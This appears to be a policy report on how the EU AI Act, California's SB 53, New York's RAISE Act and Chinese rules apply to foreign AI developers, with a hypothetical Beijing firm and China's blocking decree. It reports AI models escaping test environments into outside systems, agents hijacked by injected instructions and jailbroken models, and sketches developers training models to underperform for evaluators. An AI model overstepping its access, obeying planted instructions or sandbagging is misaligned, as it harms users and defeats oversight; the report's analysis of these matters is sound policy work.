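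Berlin's data protection commissioner used the same legal argument as the Irish regulator against DeepSeek, saying the company had not shown that data sent to China was adequately protected. In May the commissioner asked DeepSeek to fix this or withdraw its apps, and DeepSeek did not comply. In June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content, which obliged the two companies to review them. The commissioner could not reach DeepSeek's offices or servers, but Apple and Google had a lot of app store business in Germany to protect.

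### Could data law do the work of safety law?

Privacy regulators have staff, legal powers and ways to make it hard for a firm to reach customers, which is much of what a safety regulator would need. South Korea's regulator got DeepSeek to change its practices in about two months without sending anyone to China.

The most useful feature of data laws may be that they can put the burden of proof on the firm. The Irish regulator didn't have to inspect anything in Beijing, because TikTok had to prove that its data transfers were safe. A safety law could likewise let a firm sell a model only after the firm showed that it had tested the model and dealt with the dangers it found. This would work less well than it does for privacy, because the Irish regulator could check TikTok's account of Chinese law against published statutes, whereas a safety regulator would have to judge test results from a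 laboratory it couldn't enter. It might also receive wrong information about those results, as the Irish regulator did about the servers.

The bigger problem is that the American rule applies only to personal data. Dagher points out that American companies can therefore still sell Chinese laboratories most of the material those laboratories now train on, such as worked solutions written by experts and simulated tasks. A company could sell exercises that teach a model to break into computer networks, because these would normally contain no personal data, but it would break the law by licensing the fingerprints of 1,001 Americans. Dagher wants the Justice Department to write a second rule for AI training data, but that would also be a security control and would not make Chinese developers' models safer.

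Blocking an app also doesn't stop people from using model weights they have already downloaded. An Italian company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers sends no conversations to China, so it avoids the privacy problem. A regulator who cared only about data transfers might reasonably prefer the downloaded version, but it can be less safe than the app because DeepSeek can't see what the company's users are doing, correct a fault or cut anyone off.

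Data law can hinder safety work. Suppose Banyan's American chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice, and the engineers who can fix it are in Beijing. They would want to read thousands of real conversations. The American rule would apply once these included health data on more than 10,000 people in a year. The rule exempts data sharing that is a routine part of complying with federal law. If only a state law required the investigation, Banyan could not use that exemption, and the engineers would have to work under the security requirements while the chatbot kept giving the advice.

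## Which AI safety laws apply to developers based abroad?

In the Banyan chatbot example, the data exemption depended on whether a federal or a state law required the investigation. That law would probably be a state one, because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. The main safety laws for large models are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect on 1 January 2027) and China's rules on generative AI. All of them can apply to a developer based abroad, usually because it supplies a model to people in the places they cover.

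### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists examples from the European Commission's guidelines, including supplying a model through an API, in a mobile app, as a copy on a customer's servers or as a download from a public repository. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

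The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", such as those that could help with biological weapons or escape human control. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a smaller model that is just as capable. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends.

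A foreign developer of such a model must also:

- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and document the results;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack;
- keep technical records and give information to companies that build on the model;
- have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data;
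- appoint a representative in the EU before supplying the model there.

The representative keeps the technical records for ten years and gives officials someone in Europe to deal with instead of the developer, though it may know only what the developer has told it. If it has reason to believe the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

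Developers of smaller open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties, including the duty to appoint a representative, if they meet conditions on licensing and payment. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, as the National Law Review notes, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Officials can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

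*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with turnover above €500 million. For a company the size of MiniMax, €15 million would be about a fifth of a year's revenue. The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model, so a developer that keeps its records in Beijing and refuses to share them can still be fined.

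The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about testing, incidents and security.

### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the European threshold, although later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The main duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a laboratory within Alibaba would easily exceed that figure, while an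 independent start-up with an equally capable model might not.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

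California's SB 53 doesn't say where a developer or its users must be. The state's courts generally presume that its laws don't apply to conduct elsewhere, so a foreign developer with no customers or staff in California could reasonably argue that SB 53 doesn't cover it. A developer that sells in California would find this much harder to argue. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork came from other states.

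Lawmakers replaced much of the text of New York's RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53 and adopted the same definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on large companies, as Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

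The New York law does mention location. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says it covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. This could be very broad. If a Manhattan bank downloads a Chinese developer's weights and runs them on its own computers, the model is operating in New York, even if the developer has never had a customer there. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises a narrower group, companies that do business in New York. A court might also refuse to hear a case against a developer whose only link to the state was someone else's download.

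### Federal law and the states

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) found that as of 15 August 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal statute, and that states supplied many of the binding rules. The main federal guidance on managing AI risks is voluntary.

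Trump has also tried to limit state laws. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to override it, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Neither appears to have happened to SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

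In September 2026, senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would add federal duties and create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, a foreign developer selling to Americans would have almost no safety duties specific to large models, though the investment, chip and data rules would still apply.

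### China

China's main safety rules for chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese law, the internet regulator can have other organisations take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

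Before launching a service in China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. Officials apply this requirement broadly to public chatbots. Providers must also cooperate with inspections and explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. Chinese regulators therefore have more power over a product's launch than California or New York does.

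However, the assessment is mostly about content. A technical standard from February 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. Developers were also supposed to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but the standard set no pass mark for these risks.

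Later Chinese measures address these risks somewhat more directly. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening AI risk monitoring and safety supervision, without requiring developers to run any particular test.

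The 2023 measures do not cover models offered only abroad, because they expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory in Beijing could therefore sell a chatbot in Europe without the security assessment it would need to offer the same chatbot to the public in China.

### A developer in Beijing

Poplar, another invented firm, has its headquarters in Beijing and revenue of $600 million a year. It trains a language model in Malaysia on 50 trillion tokens. The model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, so training takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Poplar publishes the weights on a public website and sells access to customers in Paris and San Francisco, but offers nothing to the public in China. The data centre has any American chip licence it needs.

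| Law | Poplar sells access and publishes the weights | Poplar only publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, appoint a representative, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model, keep records, and publish a training summary | Probably the same |
| California's SB 53 | None: training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None, for the same reason | None |
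| US federal law | No general safety duty | No general safety duty |
| China's 2023 measures | None: no service to the public in China | None |

Poplar has a full set of duties under European law but none under the other safety laws, although it has as many customers in San Francisco as in Paris. If it had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model, California's SB 53 would require it to publish a framework, report on the new model and report incidents. New York could require much the same if someone there ran the weights.

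Poplar would probably still have European duties if it stopped the sales, because the Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. Poplar could argue that it has no commercial activity in Europe, but that argument would be stronger for a university than for a company that gives its model away to attract customers. The open-source exemption would not help either, because training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations.

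The Commission would have much less power over Poplar after the sales stopped, though, because Poplar would have no European revenue to threaten. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said in September that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Officials might get a website to remove Poplar's files, but copies already downloaded would remain.

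Poplar could also state in its licence that nobody may use the model in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then built the model into a European product would itself count as the model's provider. That company would have to meet the systemic-risk duties for a model it didn't train, and might not be able to get the training records from Beijing.

In California, the sales matter more for the larger version of the model. SB 53 defines deployment broadly enough to include giving weights away, but without customers in the state, Poplar could argue that the law doesn't cover it. If the sales were its only income, ending them would also put Poplar below the $500 million revenue threshold the following year, and it would no longer need to publish a framework, even though the model would be just as capable.

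### Why supply matters more than training

Governments have a practical reason to tie safety duties to supply, since they can stop sales in their own territory without sending anyone abroad. The approach also comes from older product laws, such as those for toys and machinery. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that the AI Act and the laws of South Korea and Vietnam all treat AI as a product. South Korea's AI law expressly covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users, and it requires larger foreign companies to appoint a local representative.

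Legislators also wanted to leave research alone, so the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. But an AI model can do damage during development, so this exemption makes less sense for AI than for a product like a toaster, which can't hurt customers until someone sells it.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google reported a similar incident in September. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

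The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which is based on Euronews reporting. Some lawyers doubt that the EU AI Act covers the incidents. Its research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, a definition that fits an accidental escape poorly. Lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the law needs updating (MLex, 2026).

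The Commission has some arguments for covering work inside a company. Once a developer supplies a model in Europe, it must assess risks from the model's development as well as its use. The guidelines treat a model's life as beginning at its first large training run, so officials can ask about training in Malaysia months before the first sale. The gap in coverage is widest for models that a developer never supplies to anyone.

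The EU AI Act may sometimes cover even models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume such models are outside the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

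Suppose Poplar has a second, stronger model that it never releases. If that model continuously checks and corrects the answers that customers in Paris receive, the Commission could say the model is essential to the service. If Poplar's engineers use it only to design their next model, the link to Europe is much weaker. If Poplar offered no product in Europe, there would be almost no link.

California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This requirement could cover the stronger model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and Poplar had enough of a connection to California. It probably would not apply to a developer that never entered the state.

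The Chinese government can send officials to Poplar's offices. Its 2023 measures exclude a model used only by the company's own engineers, but separate research ethics rules, in force since December 2023, do apply to research. They require outside experts to review some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that could endanger safety or health. It is unclear whether this requirement covers a model that designs other models, and the developer's own ethics committee conducts the first review.

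## Do developers abroad comply, or move to avoid the rules?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether real Chinese developers meet the duties that Poplar would have in Europe, because developers send notifications and incident reports to officials, who rarely publish them. The public evidence is mostly voluntary, such as signed codes, published risk frameworks and test results, and Chinese developers have produced less of it than the leading American ones. There is little sign that any developer, Chinese or otherwise, has moved to another country to escape safety law.

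### Codes and frameworks

Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 organisations had signed the whole code by September 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and no Chinese developer was listed.

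Chinese developers that haven't signed the EU code of practice may still be complying with the law, because they can show compliance in other ways. Meta also declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, but this may matter little to a developer that has few paying customers in Europe or thinks a fine unlikely.

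The EU has a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by early August 2026. Meta signed this one, but the Chinese developers of large models again did not, according to 张颖 (2026) in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The only Chinese signatory the commentary names is the computer maker Lenovo, so Beijing evidently has no general ban on signing European codes. The commentary suggests that model developers worry about China's limits on sending advanced weights abroad. That would explain their absence from the safety code better than from the labelling code, since a company can label a picture as AI-generated without sharing its weights.

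Three Chinese developers signed an international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments launched in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined by February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Signatories promised to publish a framework explaining what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. In December 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, compared the published frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a framework in July 2025, but it doesn't bind any of the three companies.

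Chinese developers publish some safety results without a framework. DeepSeek included a safety evaluation of its R1 model in the material accompanying a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it made the model's weights public.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which independent experts grade companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In July 2025, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek got an F. In December 2025, eight experts graded companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba's cloud business a D−. That put them well behind the best American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI (C+) and Google DeepMind (C), but close to the weakest, Meta and xAI (D).

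The institute notes that the index rewards voluntary disclosure, which is less common in China, where companies rely more on state regulation. A developer that files a thorough assessment privately with the Chinese internet regulator gets little credit for it. But those assessments mostly concern content, so counting them probably wouldn't have raised the grades much for dangers such as biological weapons.

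It isn't publicly clear whether any Chinese developer has appointed a representative under the AI Act. The AI Office can ask for a copy of a representative's contract, but the Act does not create a public register. Mätzler infers from the AI Office's first requests that the office expects developers to have appointed a representative already.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no AI safety regulator appears to have publicly fined a developer based in a rival state or ordered it to change or withdraw a model. The actions against DeepSeek in Italy, Germany and South Korea came from privacy regulators.

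The AI Office has so far asked developers for information. In August it asked how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, did not name the recipients. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Some of these companies may be Chinese. The publicly named recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering.

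The lack of fines is weak evidence of whether foreign developers comply, because the laws are so new. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and New York's law has not taken effect. Under the GDPR, the French privacy regulator took eight months to impose its first large fine, €50 million on Google in January 2019, even though Google had offices and many customers in France. The AI Office is also small. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a copyright request (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a Chinese developer ignored two formal requests and the Commission did nothing, that would be more revealing.

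### Testing models without the developer's help

American officials can test many Chinese models without the developers' cooperation. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, published results comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's consent because DeepSeek had published the weights of all three models.

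The largest differences were in security. CAISI gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

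The evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI measured how often the models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The jailbreaking figures may still be right, and anyone with the weights can run similar tests. But the political purpose gives Chinese developers a reason to regard CAISI as a competitor's evaluator and to withhold anything they haven't already published.

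CAISI next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out on 6 November 2025. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
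| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was close to GPT-5 in science and mathematics but well behind it in hacking. CAISI published these results five weeks after Moonshot released the weights, too late to influence the release. NIST's website lists later CAISI evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

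CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 earlier in the model's life, between its release on 16 July 2026 and 27 July, the date by which Moonshot planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes this joint test of its hacking abilities. The institutes used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The leading American models scored 76%, Kimi K3 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

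For this comparison, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model that refuses. The testers also ran fewer tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, which made their overall estimate less certain, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

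An evaluator with a model's weights can run any test it likes on its own computers. But if a test finds something alarming before release, the developer can still keep the weights private. After an open release, the developer can no longer withhold them, and people can remove the model's safeguards, as UK AISI points out.

Neither kind of test covers everything a safety regulator would want to know. The weights do not show what went wrong during training, what the developer does with unreleased models, or whether one of them has caused an accident. They also don't show whether the developer did the risk assessment that European law requires. A model could pass CAISI's tests because it isn't capable enough to do much harm.

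### Moonshot's restraint

In October 2026 Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing cyberattack material from its training to limit misuse. The removal cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still solved 81% of the tasks, about two and a half times as many as its predecessor, so it was a much better tool for attackers. Moonshot published the weights in early November. Removing the material is probably more durable than teaching a model to refuse, because someone who downloads the weights can often undo the refusals with a little extra training, while teaching missing skills takes more work. Even so, the model evidently kept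 most of the skills or could work them out from its general knowledge of programming.

Moonshot could have had several motives. If the model's training passed the European threshold, the AI Act already required Moonshot to reduce such risks. China's draft export controls would ban exports of some techniques for generating malicious code, but the ministries published the draft only a week before the release, probably too late to affect training. Moonshot may also have worried that people would misuse the model.

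Concern for its reputation seems to best explain why Moonshot removed the material, though this is a guess. British and American testers had just criticised Kimi K3 for helping with attacks, and the removal was a visible response that few paying customers would mind. Restraint would be stronger evidence of a commitment to safety if Moonshot had to give up something it could sell, such as performance on ordinary programming.

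### Do strict rules drive developers away?

Opponents of strict rules argue that safety tests are expensive and slow, so developers in strict countries either leave or fall behind. They say the country then loses both the industry and its own influence over how safe the models are. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls a version of this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it has led governments and companies to treat oversight as something they must give up to win a race.

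OpenAI has argued that regulation could drive AI developers away or help their Chinese competitors. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed, would push engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. In March 2025 it told the White House that the United States faced "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and that Chinese developers could benefit if American states passed their own AI laws.

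The claim that developers will move to avoid the rules looks weak. Within days of his 2023 remark about leaving Europe, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to do so, and the company later signed the EU's AI code of practice. It is still based in San Francisco, although California's SB 53 now applies there. Moving to Singapore would not help it much, because it would still have to comply with European law to keep its European customers.

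Giving up foreign customers would be expensive for many Chinese developers too, including MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue outside mainland China. Some large European companies are adopting Chinese models, and Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-design software, according to 张颖. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates of up to €400,000 for making an AI system comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer of large models might well spend ten times as much, but €4 million would be only about 2% of what MiniMax spent on research and development in 2025.

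The claim about falling behind is harder to dismiss. One reply is that Chinese developers face rules at home too. Abiri adds that a lead in AI doesn't last long enough to be worth the risk, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But the narrow gap could also support OpenAI's side, because even a short delay can change who is ahead in a close race. Abiri also relies partly on environmental law, where researchers have generally found that rules have small effects on competitiveness. But AI developers release new models every few months, so a delay of a few weeks probably matters more to them than to a carmaker.

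OpenAI's best point is that enforcement is unequal. California can easily fine a company in San Francisco but may struggle to collect from one in Hangzhou. If American developers pay for tests and Chinese developers ignore the same law, the law favours the Chinese ones. The record so far is too short to show whether this is happening, and the problem is as much a reason to improve enforcement abroad as to weaken the rules.

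There is better evidence that developers withhold products. A study by the research group GovAI found that 11% of advanced model releases were late or unavailable in Europe compared with the United States, according to Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). The study attributed this to data protection rules, not safety law. Meta's 2024 decision to keep some Llama models out of Europe also seems to have been mainly about data, since the company was in a dispute over training on Europeans' posts.

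Tencent may be the closest Chinese example. Its licences for several Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. Tencent doesn't give a reason in the licences, and AI safety law is at most part of the reason, because Britain has no general AI statute. All three places have active privacy regulators.

There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI developer moving to another country because of safety law. The known moves have other explanations. Manus was seeking American money and customers, Moonshot and 01.AI were preparing to list in Hong Kong, and the developers that train in Malaysia need the chips available there. However, safety laws are recent, and a founder who quietly decides never to open an office in Europe leaves no evidence.

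### Staying formally outside the rules

A developer that wants both European customers and fewer duties can try to arrange its business so that the law doesn't quite apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", meaning conduct between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. Its examples are mostly predictions, because there was little documented avoision of the AI Act when it came out in 2025. It supports them with cases from other industries, such as Chrysler designing a small car in 2001 so that it counted as a light truck under American environmental rules. A developer like Poplar, the invented firm in Beijing, could try several of these methods:

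- Put a person in between. Poplar's staff in Beijing could read a model's assessment of job applicants and send a client in Paris only their own recommendation. Poplar could then argue that nobody in the EU had used the AI's output.
- Call the work research. Poplar could rely on the AI Act's research exemption and later let the data or methods find their way into its products.
- Publish selectively. Poplar could claim the open-source exemption for a smaller model while using a restrictive licence or leaving out information that others need to use it.
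- Look less capable. Poplar could report only the benchmarks on which its model does badly, or train the model to do badly unless the user enters a password. Researchers have done this with GPT-4 and Claude.
- Pass on the duties. Poplar could define a system's intended purpose very narrowly, so that a customer who used it for anything else would become the legally responsible provider.
- Stay below the computing threshold. Poplar could train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or spread the training over so many machines that the total is hard to measure.

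Some of these ways to avoid the rules would not work well for a large language model. A company can't put an employee between a chatbot and millions of users. An evaluator might also catch a model that hides its abilities, especially if the evaluator has the weights and can train the model further.

Staying below the computing threshold is probably the most practical way to avoid the rules, because developers already make smaller models to save money, and an official couldn't easily tell whether saving money or avoiding the rules was the main motive. If Poplar cut its model from 100 billion to 33 billion parameters per token and trained it on the same data, training would take 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold. If Poplar kept the larger model in Beijing and used its answers to train the smaller one, the smaller model might be nearly as good at many tasks. The Commission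 could still add it to the strictest class, but would first have to find out how capable it was.

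## What happens when one country orders what the other forbids?

Suppose the European Commission asks Poplar, the hypothetical developer in Beijing, for records about the model it sells in Paris. If Poplar keeps the records in Beijing, Chinese law may forbid it from sending them. Poplar could then be fined in Europe for refusing or penalized in China for complying.

Conflicts this direct are uncommon. If European law requires a safety test and Chinese law has no rule about it, Poplar can run the test. If one law is stricter, Poplar can usually follow that one. But it can't obey both when one state demands a specific act that the other prohibits. Governments sometimes create such conflicts on purpose with a blocking rule, a law that forbids people and companies to obey a specified foreign law or order. The EU has had one since 1996, aimed at American sanctions. China issued its own in 2021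 and a much broader one, Decree 835, in April 2026.

### How Decree 835 works

China's cabinet published the decree on 13 April, and it took effect immediately, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). It targets foreign laws and investigations that Beijing considers improperly extended to people or conduct in China. The Justice Ministry leads the assessment and considers whether the foreign measure breaks international law, whether the foreign state has an "appropriate connection" to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and companies. The ministry may also consider "other relevant factors", which gives it a lot of discretion.

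The 2021 rules applied only when a foreign law stopped Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country, as American sanctions on Iran do. The decree has no such limit, as the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners points out, so a safety regulator's request for information could fall under it.

Once the ministry announces that a measure is improper, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. A Chinese company that has to comply anyway can apply for an exemption. The ministry can also send a prohibition order to a particular company. Fangda Partners thinks it can do this without a public notice, so outsiders may not know about every order.

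The penalties seem to depend on whether the ministry issues a prohibition order or only a public announcement. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, someone who violates a prohibition order can face fines of unspecified size, limits on trade and data transfers, and travel bans. A company that ignores a public announcement can expect an interview, an instruction to change its conduct and perhaps a lawsuit.

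Ministries can also list foreign organisations and people as "malicious entities" if they promote or take part in an improper measure. They can then freeze a listed organisation's assets in China, refuse visas to its staff, and forbid Chinese companies to give it data or do business with it. Morgan Lewis warns that "promote" might cover lobbying. If so, a European laboratory that urged the Commission to inspect Poplar's training logs could lose access to every Chinese developer, including any that wanted its help with testing.

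Chinese companies can also sue anyone who harms them by complying with an improper measure. Chinese courts already hear similar claims under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) describes a case involving Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker on the US Entity List. A Singaporean shipping company refused to carry Hikvision's products because of American export controls, and the Shanghai Maritime Court awarded damages to Hikvision's Hong Kong subsidiary. Both parties to the contract were from outside mainland China and had chosen Singapore law, but the court applied the Chinese statute. A cloud company that stopped renting chips to a Chinese developer because of the November chip rule might face a similar claim. The claim would matter most if the cloud company had assets in China.

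### What Beijing has blocked so far

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued the country's first blocking order on 2 May 2026, under the 2021 rules rather than the new decree. The United States had accused five Chinese oil refineries of dealing in Iranian oil, frozen their assets and banned transactions with them. According to the law firm Reed Smith, MOFCOM told Chinese citizens and organisations not to recognise or enforce these sanctions, or comply with restrictions under US Executive Orders 13902 and 13846.

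A bank with offices in Shanghai and New York risks American sanctions penalties if it deals with the refineries, and a fine in China if it refuses because of the sanctions. There is little public evidence of what banks and suppliers have done since May. A bank can give a commercial reason for turning a refinery away, so compliance with the American sanctions may leave no trace. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) cites reports that President Trump was considering lifting the sanctions after visiting China in May.

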